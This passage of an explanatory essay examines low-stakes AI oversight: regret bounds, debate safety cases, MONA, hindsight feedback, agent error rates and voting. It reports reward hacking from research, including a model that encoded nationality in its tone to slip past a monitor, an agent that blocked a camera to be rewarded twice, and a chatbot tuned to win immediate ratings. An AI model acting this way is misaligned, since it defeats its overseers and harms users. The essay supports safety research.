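This turns one long task into T separate decisions, each with its own cost. *Online learning* is the branch of theory that deals with learners who make decisions one after another and adjust after each. For a simple case, suppose that the agent repeatedly chooses between two kinds of script, and let w be the probability that it picks the first kind. After each choice, it learns how much better one script would have been than the other, and it moves w a little towards the better one:

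new w = w − ηg

Here g is the slope of the expected cost as w increases, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Let w* be the best fixed probability in hindsight. Squaring the distance to w* before and after the adjustment gives

(new w − w*)² = (w − w*)² − 2ηg(w − w*) + η²g²

The proof needs convexity at this point. A cost curve is *convex* if it never dips below any of its tangent lines, as with a straight line or a bowl. For such a curve, g(w − w*) is at least as large as the extra cost of using w instead of w*. An expensive choice therefore has to move w closer to w*, apart from the small term η²g². Rearranging gives

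extra cost ≤ [(w − w*)² − (new w − w*)²]/(2η) + ηg²/2

When we sum over T steps, the squared distances cancel except for the first, which is at most 1 because w is a probability. The slope is at most ρ, so the total extra cost is at most 1/(2η) + ηρ²T/2, which equals ρ√T when η = 1/(ρ√T). If a step would take w outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it back to the nearest end brings it closer to w*. With ρ = $10, the extra cost over 10,000 decisions is at most $1,000, or an average of 10 cents per decision.

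The cost in this example is convex because it is a straight line in w, but the cost of a neural network's decisions is not convex in the network's millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Following the slope may therefore lead to a setting that is better than its neighbours but far worse than the best one, and then the proof fails. Christiano acknowledged this but replied that poor optimisation would hurt aligned and unaligned systems alike, so the fair comparison is with the best system that training can find. He called that argument heuristic and said he would revise his view if experiments contradicted it.

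### When the bound says nothing

Each decision can lose at most ρ, so T decisions can lose at most ρT. Ignoring constants, the bound of ρk√T is informative only if it is smaller than ρT, which requires the latency k to be less than √T. The latency must be below 100 steps for 10,000 decisions and below 1,000 for a million.

Suppose a company's agent takes 10,000 steps a week and the company retrains it every week, so k is about 10,000. The bound gives no guarantee until T passes k², or 100 million steps, which takes about 192 years. It also gives no guarantee within a single run of 1,000 steps with no retraining.

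Christiano worked through only the case k = 1 and wrote that longer latencies were basically the same. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) shows that for convex costs and a constant delay of k steps, the best guarantee grows as √(kT), which is better than his goal of k√T. One way to achieve this is to use k separate learners in turn. Each makes T/k decisions and gets its feedback before its next turn, so it loses at most about ρ√(T/k), and together they lose at most about ρ√(kT). Slow retraining is therefore less damaging than k√T would imply. With weekly retraining, the √(kT) bound falls below the maximum loss after the first week and reaches a tenth of it after 100 weeks.

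Feedback on an agent's work also arrives unevenly, because some mistakes show at once and others take months to appear. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) proves a bound for convex losses in which delays add a term proportional to the square root of their sum. If 9,900 of 10,000 decisions get immediate feedback and 100 get it after 5,000 steps, the delays sum to 500,000, and the square root is about 707. If all 10,000 decisions waited 5,000 steps, the square root would be about 7,071. A few late discoveries therefore needn't stop a learner from improving, although its bad decisions still do damage in the meantime.

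The same paper covers a learner that sees only the loss from its own choice, which resembles an overseer who scores only the proposed step. For a learner with n adjustable parameters, this adds a term to the bound that grows as T^(3/4) × √n over T steps. The term reaches T when n reaches √T, so after a million steps the bound guarantees nothing for a learner with 1,000 or more parameters.

### A thousand small pieces

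All of this assumes that someone can calculate the value of each decision. Christiano wrote that we can't hope to do that, partly because the best choice may depend on facts that nobody will learn for years. He would settle for a system that does as well as an aligned one by the best judgement available at the time.

He also warned that a low-stakes situation can be very dangerous. Even in a world where safeguards force any big change to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days, AI could cause enormous trouble if people didn't understand what it was doing, because the situation could deteriorate one small step at a time.

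An overseer who approves steps one at a time can miss a large loss that builds up from small mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 small changes to a company's prices, each of which moves yearly profit by $10. If mistakes are equally likely to help or hurt, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is a gain or loss of around $1,000. If the overseer has a blind spot that makes every mistake a loss, the total loss is $100,000. In both cases ρ is $10, and no single change is large enough to justify closer review.

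In the essay's comments, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, wrote that he thought the assumption's main benefit was to remove the worry about *distributional shift*, in which a system meets situations unlike those it trained on. Under the assumption, the system may behave badly there for a while, but nothing terrible happens before it learns from the new data. Shah suggested that assuming the system is trying to maximise the true reward would give an equally clean problem. Christiano objected that this leaves unclear what the system should do in a new situation when several readings of the reward are reasonable.

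Christiano and Shah came closer to agreeing on what the assumption describes. Low stakes are a property of the system's environment, so a designer can't simply declare that a system has them. Christiano added that if a training method itself creates high stakes, the designer has to deal with them. Shah then revised his summary to say that an assumption about the environment is harder to exploit unfairly than one about the AI. He kept his warning that bureaucracy and safeguards may not help if none of them can understand what the system is doing.

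Another commenter pointed out that a system that retrains on every new situation doesn't have to generalise far, but its overseers do, because they have to rate the new situations correctly. If they don't, more retraining makes the system better at repeating their mistakes.

### A safety case that counts wrong answers

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, use the low-stakes assumption in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. They sketch one for an agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works on a question for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and returns a research paper, and then the company resets the data centre.

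During training, two AI systems debate whether an answer is correct, and a model that imitates human judges decides who wins. The debates continue after deployment, with questions such as whether a proposed action is the right next one, and the company retrains the agent on the results every k steps. The safety case allows for mistakes that this training never removes. Let ε′ be the share of cases in which a well-trained agent is still wrong. The possible loss is then

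O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

The second term grows in proportion to T. The next table gives both terms for ρ = $10, k = 1 and ε′ = 1%, leaving out constants.

| Decisions (T) | Loss while learning (ρk√T) | Loss from lasting mistakes (ρε′T) | Largest possible loss (ρT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100 | $10 | $1,000 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $10,000,000 |

After 10,000 decisions, the lasting mistakes dominate, and faster retraining barely helps. Buhl and colleagues expect the judges' random errors to average out over training, so they worry about systematic ones, such as claims that exploit human biases. That is reasonable for what the agent learns, but if a judgement also decides whether a step goes ahead, a random error can still let a bad step through.

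They limit the damage by limiting the number of steps. Suppose it takes Z bad actions in one run to cause an unacceptable outcome. If a run has 1,000 actions, Z is 5 and each action has an independent 0.1% probability of being bad, the chance of five or more bad actions is about 0.4%. If that probability is 1%, the chance is about 97%. Their main concern is deliberate sabotage, but because they assume every error does as much harm as it could, the count also covers honest mistakes. It does not account for a shared cause that could make several of those mistakes occur together.

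The reset prevents errors from adding up across runs. Without it, 50 runs at the lower rate would contain about 50 bad actions. Like a rollback, the reset can't undo effects outside the system, and the research paper leaves the data centre and people act on it. A separate checker therefore debates each paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. But Buhl and colleagues note that such checks might miss errors that are harmless individually but harmful together, which is the problem Christiano warned about. Their sketch doesn't solve it. Debating each action inside the data centre helps somewhat, but they expect to need other methods too.

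They say that the whole argument isn't strong with current techniques and that it fails in high-stakes settings. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more broadly for paying too little attention to hazards over a system's whole life. This omission is serious for errors with late effects, because a safety case that is sound at deployment also has to provide for what people discover months later.

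### Approval before the consequences are known

An overseer who approves a step has to forecast what it will lead to. In MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), that forecast is the only source of long-term planning in training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed the method to prevent *reward hacking*, where a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it.

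In ordinary reinforcement learning, training strengthens an action if high rewards follow at any later step. With MONA, an action gets credit only for its immediate reward and for the overseer's estimate of how much it helps the rest of the task:

MONA reward = immediate reward + approval

The agent can still learn long plans, because a far-sighted overseer approves of early steps that prepare for later ones. Training gives it no incentive to prepare for something she doesn't see the point of. A single bad step that looks good to her still earns approval, so Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step small enough for her to evaluate accurately.

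In one experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reviewed synthetic loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote the application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitoring model penalised any mention of nationality. Gemini then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it 100% of the time.

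The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than is possible without information about nationality, yet the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The model had learned to signal nationality through tone. It described one Welsh teacher's small loan and stable job as reassuring, but described the same facts with more doubt when the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English". Changing nationalities throughout the data greatly reduced its score. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without information about nationality, and changing nationalities made no difference. MONA did not pass the reward for the final decision back to the rewriting step, so training did not favour a revealing tone.

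The monitor had surprisingly little effect on the results. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results were much the same. They think the model tended not to mention nationality from the start. The experiment is therefore good evidence that cutting off later rewards prevents this kind of hacking, but we can learn little from it about how accurate an overseer's approval has to be.

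A simpler experiment varied that accuracy. In a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera with a box and collect the reward twice. With perfect forecasts, an agent trained one step at a time did the task properly. As the forecasts got noisier, the agent had to consider more future steps to do well, which also made it more likely to block the camera. At a suitable setting, it could still do the task without cheating despite a lot of noise. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the published contrast between MONA and ordinary training in this environment.

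Random noise in an overseer's ratings does less harm than a consistent mistake. Suppose an overseer rates one way of testing software at 0.8 when its true value is 0.5, and correctly rates another at 0.7. An agent trained with MONA picks the first way every time and loses 0.2 on each task, or 200 over 1,000 tasks. An agent trained on outcomes would discover that the second way works better. In MONA, outcomes neither reward the agent for exploiting the overseer's errors nor correct those errors. The overseer could study past failures to make better forecasts, but this would let outcomes back into training, though more slowly.

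Daniel Filan raised a harder case in an interview with David Lindner, one of the paper's authors. An overseer has no reason to approve a step if she doesn't see that it will lead to a high reward later, and she will refuse it if she sees both the reward and the objectionable way of getting it. But she might approve it if she foresees the good result and not how the agent will reach it. For example, she might let the agent launch an automated optimiser because she knows it will meet its target, without knowing how. Lindner agreed that MONA could fail in this way but thought such partial foresight was less likely than either alternative. But it seems common in software, where people often run scripts whose purpose they know without having read the contents.

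### Feedback after simulated consequences

The opposite approach is to ask for a rating once the consequences are visible. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that people who rate an AI's advice immediately are rating expectations that the advice has just shaped. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, has a model simulate what the user would do next and how it would turn out before anyone rates the advice. For example, a shopper who hears that a television has 8K resolution may be delighted until the simulation shows her that it doesn't.

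One shopping chatbot was trained on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after simulated outcomes. A language model gave the ratings in both cases. Then 200 people shopped with one chatbot or the other. *True utility* is −1 if the shopper buys an item that lacks the required feature and 0 if they buy nothing. If they buy a suitable item, true utility is the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price they paid.

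| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Right after the conversation, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one left its users worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. An overseer who approved advice at that point would not have known about this difference.

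Farquhar and colleagues warn that the hindsight in this method can bring back the hacking that MONA prevents. In a related test on the loan applications, they passed each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and used the resulting score as approval, instead of asking whether the application looked good. The model being trained soon learned to convey nationality through tone again, because the copy responded to it.

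The two experiments differ in whether the measured outcome can be trusted. In the shop, the outcome shows whether the television has the required feature, which is what the buyer wanted to know. In the loan data, optimising for the outcome makes things worse because it rewards discrimination that the designers wanted to prevent. When an overseer makes honest approval errors whose effects appear late, hindsight is more useful than her forecast if the measured outcome is what she cares about. Where a system can raise the measured outcome without doing the job, her forecast is safer, although it will contain mistakes that training doesn't correct.

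The simulation used for hindsight also has to run far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture cause and effect in long, multi-stage processes. In the database migration, a simulation that ran as far as step 34 would show a working table and a connected billing system, and the overseer would approve the script again. She would need a simulation that included the invoices and checked who received them.

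## Whether errors compound in measured agent runs

The calculations so far used illustrative rates that stayed constant throughout a run. In real runs, an agent may become safer once it settles into a task, or its mistakes may lead to more mistakes. Most of the available data come from agents working without an overseer.

### A half-life for each agent

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, runs agents on tasks for which it has timed or estimated how long a person would take. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. METR's 2025 data covered 170 tasks in software, security, reasoning and machine learning. The best agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had a horizon of 59 minutes.

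In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), an essay for that research organisation, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need. The 50% horizon h is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance, and the chance of completing a task of t minutes is

2^(−t/h)

This is the baseline without repair, except that task length is measured in minutes of human work instead of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. With a half-life of 59 minutes, an agent would complete 24% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. It would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of up to 19 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of up to about 50 seconds. METR estimated the 80% horizon at 15 minutes, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

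Ord laid his curves over METR's for six agents and judged that his fitted about as well overall, with one adjustable number instead of two. He called the result suggestive and left a formal comparison to others. He also took it as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The inference about recovery is weak, because the hazard in the three-state chain with r = 0.25 also becomes nearly constant after about ten steps, even though most errors get repaired. A constant hazard only suggests that the balance between new errors, repairs and permanent failures stays the same.

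The human data did not fit a constant hazard. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures. He also noted that the graph combined people of different abilities, which could produce the same shape even if each person had a constant hazard.

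### Hazards that seem to fall

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change with time. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, the chance of success is

2^(−(t/h)^κ)

The shape parameter κ is 1 if the hazard is constant, below 1 if it falls and above 1 if it rises. At κ = 0.6, for example, the hazard at 100 minutes is 40% of the hazard at 10 minutes.

Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones and about 0.37 for people. He took these values to mean that models improve during a task and that people improve faster. More capable models had lower hazards overall, but their κ was no lower. He warned that the estimates rest on limited data.

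In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong. He was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model, and he put the typical value for agents at about 0.6. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits better.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) uses a third curve, in which success is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. The success rate is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where t is task length and h is the 50% horizon. The two horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet imply a slope β of about 1. The next table compares the curves for a 50% horizon of one hour.

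| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 (agents) | Weibull, κ = 0.37 (people) | METR's curve, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% | 86% | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 0.002% | 3% | 14% | 6% |

The Weibull curve for agents and METR's curve are close in the middle, where most of the data lie. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's for seven others. The curves differ for very short and very long tasks, and Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's. A company that needs an agent to be 99% reliable therefore can't learn from these data how long a task it can safely assign.

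### Easy tasks and hard tasks

A falling hazard across many tasks doesn't show that any single run becomes safer. For example, an agent might start 1,000 easy tasks with a constant hazard of 0.2% per minute and 1,000 hard tasks with a constant hazard of 2% per minute. The hard tasks fail sooner, so easy tasks make up a growing share of those still running, and the overall hazard falls even though the hazard of each task stays the same.

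| Minutes | Easy runs not yet failed | Hard runs not yet failed | Average hazard per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.10% |
| 60 | 887 | 301 | 0.66% |
| 120 | 787 | 91 | 0.39% |
| 240 | 619 | 8 | 0.22% |

Each run's hazard stays constant, but the average hazard falls by four fifths because the hard runs fail early and leave the sample. If half of METR's tasks at every length were easy and half were hard, its data would show the same pattern, and a Weibull fit would give κ below 1.

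How closely an overseer needs to review later steps depends on which explanation is right. If hazards fall within runs, she can review those steps less closely. If hazards stay constant within each run, her only reason to do so is that a run that has lasted four hours is probably an easy one. That reason doesn't apply if she already knows the task is hard, because the last minute is then as risky as the first.

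Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that when β is below 1, hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task can all produce METR's success curve, given the right mix of task difficulties. Distinguishing them requires running the same task more than once.

With a constant hazard λ, one run of a t-minute task succeeds with probability e^(−λt). Two runs both succeed with probability e^(−2λt), which is also the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. This is true for any λ, so it also holds for a mixture of easy and hard tasks. In the example, two runs of a 60-minute task both succeed 44% of the time, as does a single run of a 120-minute task. The single task with the same success rate would be more than twice as long if hazards fell within runs, and less than twice as long if they rose.

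In METR's data, the matching task is usually less than twice as long. Ruiqi Zhao found no model whose 95% confidence interval was entirely within the range for falling hazards. For the five frontier models in METR's older data release, every interval based on runs from different batches was within the range for rising hazards. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's finding that the 50% horizon for four successes out of four was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for one success. It would be four times shorter if hazards were constant, and even shorter if they fell.

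These results depend on assumptions that cannot be checked from the data. Runs of the same task have to be independent once its difficulty is fixed, the mix of difficulties has to be the same at every length, and a one-hour task has to behave like the first hour of a longer one. A server fault that makes several runs fail together can make hazards seem to rise when they don't, which is why Zhao compares runs from different batches. Estimated hazards could also rise only because human time is a poor measure of difficulty. Ord was therefore premature in accepting falling hazards as a claim about what happens within a run, although the flatter curve may still predict success on tasks like METR's.

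Counting an agent's own steps doesn't solve the problem. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared successful and failed coding runs and found that the failed runs of two agents were between 12.6% and 82.5% longer. But failure can make a run longer, because an agent that is stuck keeps trying. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of 9,374 coding runs in which the link between length and failure reversed once the researchers controlled for task difficulty.

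*InteractiveWorld* (2026) avoids part of this problem by measuring task length from a reference solution. Success was lower on longer tasks across 120 tasks and eight models. The paper claims only an association, because longer tasks may also have harder steps. A causal test has to lengthen a task without making its steps harder.

### Mistakes in the agent's own history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed such a test. They begin with the baseline without repair, rearranged to give the number of steps H that a model can complete with probability s when its accuracy per step is p:

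H = ln s / ln p

At s = 50%, raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of steps from 69 to 693. That gain of 0.9 percentage points would look minor on a test of single steps, but it makes the possible task ten times longer. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, and their experiments tested whether it does.

The task was to keep a running sum. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn it received one word, looked up its number, added it to the sum and reported the new total. The model was given both the knowledge (the dictionary) and the plan (the words), so it only had to carry out the plan, and later turns were no harder than the first.

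Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models in the first experiment, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the drop was not just due to early mistakes making later totals wrong.

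To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in its history with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Three much larger models, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect with an error-free history, but became less accurate as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*. Since they changed the errors and kept the task the same, the experiment shows that errors in the history caused the drop.

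Qwen3 thinking models, which reason at length before answering, did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 only on how many additions they could do in a single turn. GPT-5 did 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 did 432, but those results don't show whether earlier mistakes affect either model.

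In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in thinking models. They gave 11 models hard questions, with or without a wrong draft solution, and asked them to check any draft before answering. On one set of competition problems, a single wrong draft cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 18% and Qwen3-32B's from 65% to 41%. GPT-5 lost at most about 6 percentage points on any of the four competition sets, and Gemini 3 Pro at most about 4. Each set had only 10 to 21 questions, so the small drops are uncertain. Telling models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most of the benchmarks where this was tried.

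This comparison is also causal, because only the draft changed. Unlike in an agent's run, the draft was often another model's work and each question stood alone. Still, these models had to read the draft, much as an agent usually has to read its earlier work to continue, whereas the Qwen3 models in the running-sum task could ignore their old answers. The effect therefore persists in some thinking models but seems much smaller in the strongest 2025 models tested. Neither study tested a newer model with errors planted in its history during a long agent task.

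Models may also repeat the mistakes they see. *Pigeonholing* (2026) placed wrong answers in conversations about multiple-choice science questions. Seven open-weight models then answered the questions, and more than 75% of their wrong answers matched one already in the conversation.

For the three-state chain, these results mean the agent's error rate e can be higher in the contaminated state than in the clean one. Rahman and colleagues' software agents went wrong far more often after a wrong step, but that could have been because hard steps occurred in a row. The planted errors show that a mistake can cause further mistakes, at least in some models. An approval error could therefore do harm even after someone has repaired the database, if the bad script remains in the agent's history. In the running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues improved accuracy by showing a model only its most recent turns.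 That works when the model needs only the last total, but a software agent may need to refer to a decision it made 200 steps earlier.

### How often agents recover

Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful coding runs recovered from an error, but that figure excludes failed runs. All 1,184 failed runs also contained an error. Of the roughly 1,617 runs with an error, only about 433 (27%) succeeded.

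In the failed runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, while the median run lasted 27 steps. If such errors occurred at a constant rate, a median of 7 would imply a mean of about 10. The actual mean was 11.9, so slightly more errors came late than a constant rate would produce. The error rate could fall as a run goes on, but a mix of easy and hard tasks could explain the difference equally well. The sample also excludes successful runs.

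Visible signs of error, such as an error message, appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Before recovery became impossible, the agent responded to at least one sign in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends more on acting on a sign than on receiving one. But agents had less time to act in the failed runs, since half had become unrecoverable by around step 12, while the median first visible sign came around step 16. The comparison shows an association, and Zhao and colleagues call their comparisons between systems observational.

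In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) checked whether a small model, Qwen3-8B, recovered from each of its errors. They used BFCL-v3, which tests the use of software tools over several turns, and τ²-Bench, in which an agent serves customers under a set of rules. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged which steps were wrong and whether the agent later corrected them.

| Measure | BFCL-v3 | τ²-Bench | Both |
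|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one error | 79% | 96% | 84% |
| Steps that were wrong | 16% | 29% | 19% |
| Wrong steps later repaired | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| Runs with errors in which the agent repaired all of them | 18% | 3% | 14% |

The agent repaired individual errors about equally often on both benchmarks, but it was much less likely to repair all of its errors on τ²-Bench, where it made more of them. It repaired fewer than one in five errors by the end of the run, whereas in the chain's faster-repair case, five in six are repaired before they become permanent. These rates don't show why the agent recovered when it did.

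Li and Cai also compared training methods, which does allow a causal conclusion. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the model's errors but barely changed the share it repaired. To teach recovery, their own method restarts the agent from saved points in flawed runs, with a hint about what to reconsider, and trains it on the results. This raised the share of errors repaired by only 2.5 percentage points more than the ordinary method did.

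Recovery attempts can also do harm. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared what happened from the same point in a run with and without a recovery step. This tests the effect of recovery directly, which a count of repaired errors can't do. Some recovery steps rescued a failing run, and others disrupted a run that would have succeeded. A program that chose when to intervene raised success on simulated household tasks from 70.3% to 73.3% with the model Qwen3-14B.

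### What changes when someone approves each step

Nobody approved each step in most of these runs, so we can estimate from them how often agents err and repair their own errors, but not how often an overseer misses a bad step. That miss rate has to come from a different study. If 19% of proposed steps are wrong and the overseer misses one in five of them, the entry rate (the share of proposed steps that are wrong but get approved) is about 4%.

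The measured repair rates may also be too high for errors that an overseer has approved. Suppose an agent working alone makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and later repairs 80% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, or half of the total. Now add an overseer who misses 10% of the obvious errors and 60% of the subtle ones. She lets through 5 obvious errors and 30 subtle ones, of which the agent repairs 4 and 6. The repair rate falls from 50% to 29%, although the agent is no worse at repairing either kind. The overseer still halves the number of errors left unrepaired, from 50 to 25.

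Zhao and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a role much like an overseer's. The model read only the beginning of a run and judged whether the run had already become unrecoverable. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it flagged fewer than 9% of failed runs before they became unrecoverable and detected at most 29% of those already beyond recovery. It detected 29% when it knew the task's name and requirements but 18% when it knew only the name, so an overseer probably needs to know what the task requires as well as what each command does. However, the model was judging the run as a whole and could not refuse a step.

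The causes of the errors also suggest why reading commands may not be enough to catch them. In 31% of the failed runs, the decisive error was an unverified assumption about the task or the computer. In one run, an agent tried at step 2 to move into a project's folder. The command failed without printing anything, so the result looked the same as success. The agent then built a whole website in the wrong folder, and the first error message appeared at step 23. An overseer would have seen ordinary commands for writing web pages, each reasonable if the agent was in the right folder. Checking the current folder at step 3 would have revealed the mistake.

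## A million steps without error by voting on each one

When an overseer rejects a bad step before it is carried out, there is no error to repair later. On some tasks, a language model can reject bad steps by voting on its own answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that asks a model for the same step several times and carries out only the winning answer. MAKER has no later review or rollback, so its recovery rate r in the three-state chain is zero, and it can succeed only by keeping the entry rate q extremely low.

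### Twenty disks, one call per move

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Researchers at Apple had earlier asked reasoning models for whole solutions. Cognizant, whose lab built MAKER, reports in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) that those models failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves.

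MAKER makes separate calls to the model for every move. Each call contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy that solves the puzzle. The strategy says that the model should move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise make the only legal move that leaves it alone. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, and the position that wins the vote goes into the next call. In the running-sum experiments, mistakes in the model's history made it less accurate. That can't happen here because the model sees none of its older answers.

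For each move, MAKER collects replies until one answer has k more votes than any other. Two replies count as the same answer only if they match exactly. MAKER discards a reply that is longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words) or breaks the required format, for instance by listing a position that doesn't contain each disk exactly once. It then samples a new one instead of trying to repair it.

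Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured how often different models got a single move wrong. From this they calculated the lead k needed for a 95% chance of a faultless run, and what the run would cost. The next table shows some estimates from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*.

| Model | Error rate per move | Lead needed (k) | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
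| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.7% | 6 | $14,600 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | none | none |

The researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini because they found its provider's service more reliable, although GPT-OSS-20B looked cheapest. With k = 3, the model completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error, at a projected cost of about a third of a cent per move. Without voting, it would have an even chance of making a mistake within 315 moves.

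### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose that each reply to a step gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. This is the worst case for a given p, because all the wrong votes go to one answer.

Now take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, such as right, wrong, right, right, right for k = 3. If we swap every vote, we get a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The first sequence has probability p⁴(1 − p) and the second has probability p(1 − p)⁴, so the first is (p/(1 − p))³ times as likely. This ratio is the same for every such pair, because the winner always has exactly three more votes than the loser. For any k, the right answer is therefore (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely to win as the wrong one, and its chance of winning is

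1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The chance of a faultless run is this number raised to the power of the number of steps. The next table shows it for p = 0.99 and 1,048,575 steps.

| Lead (k) | Chance that the wrong answer wins a step | Expected wrong steps | Chance of a faultless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | about 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | about 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
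| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 0.0001 | 99.99% |

Raising k by one makes errors about 99 times rarer, so the same reliability then covers a run 99 times as long. This is why k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If we will accept an average of a wrong steps in a run of N, we need roughly

k ≥ ln(N/a)/ln(p/(1 − p))

For p = 0.99 and a = 0.05, which gives about a 95% chance of a faultless run, a million steps require k = 4, 100 million require k = 5 and a billion require k = 6. The average step takes only slightly more than k calls, because most votes are unanimous.

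At GPT-4.1 mini's measured error rate, voting with k = 3 accepts a wrong answer about once in 93 million steps. In the formula q = e × m, this is equivalent to an overseer who misses about one bad proposal in 200,000. The predicted chance of a faultless run was 99%, so the success was expected. With k = 2, the predicted chance would have been 0.6%.

### When every voter makes the same mistake

These calculations assume that p is the same at every step and that the replies err independently. Suppose instead that on one step in 100,000, every reply contains the same wrong answer. That answer wins however large k is, so about ten errors remain over 1,048,575 steps. With p = 0.99 on the other steps, the expected total is 11.6 errors at k = 3 and 10.5 at k = 4 or higher. The chance of a faultless run is at most about 1 in 36,000, and raising it to even odds would require steps where every reply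 is wrong in the same way to be rarer than one in 1.5 million.

A flaw this rare is hard to find in advance. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on about 10,000 random steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. But if the model would get one step in 100,000 wrong both times, a sample of that size would miss every such step nine times out of ten. The full run is much better evidence, because no wrong answer won the vote at any of its million steps, but it applies only to this model and this puzzle.

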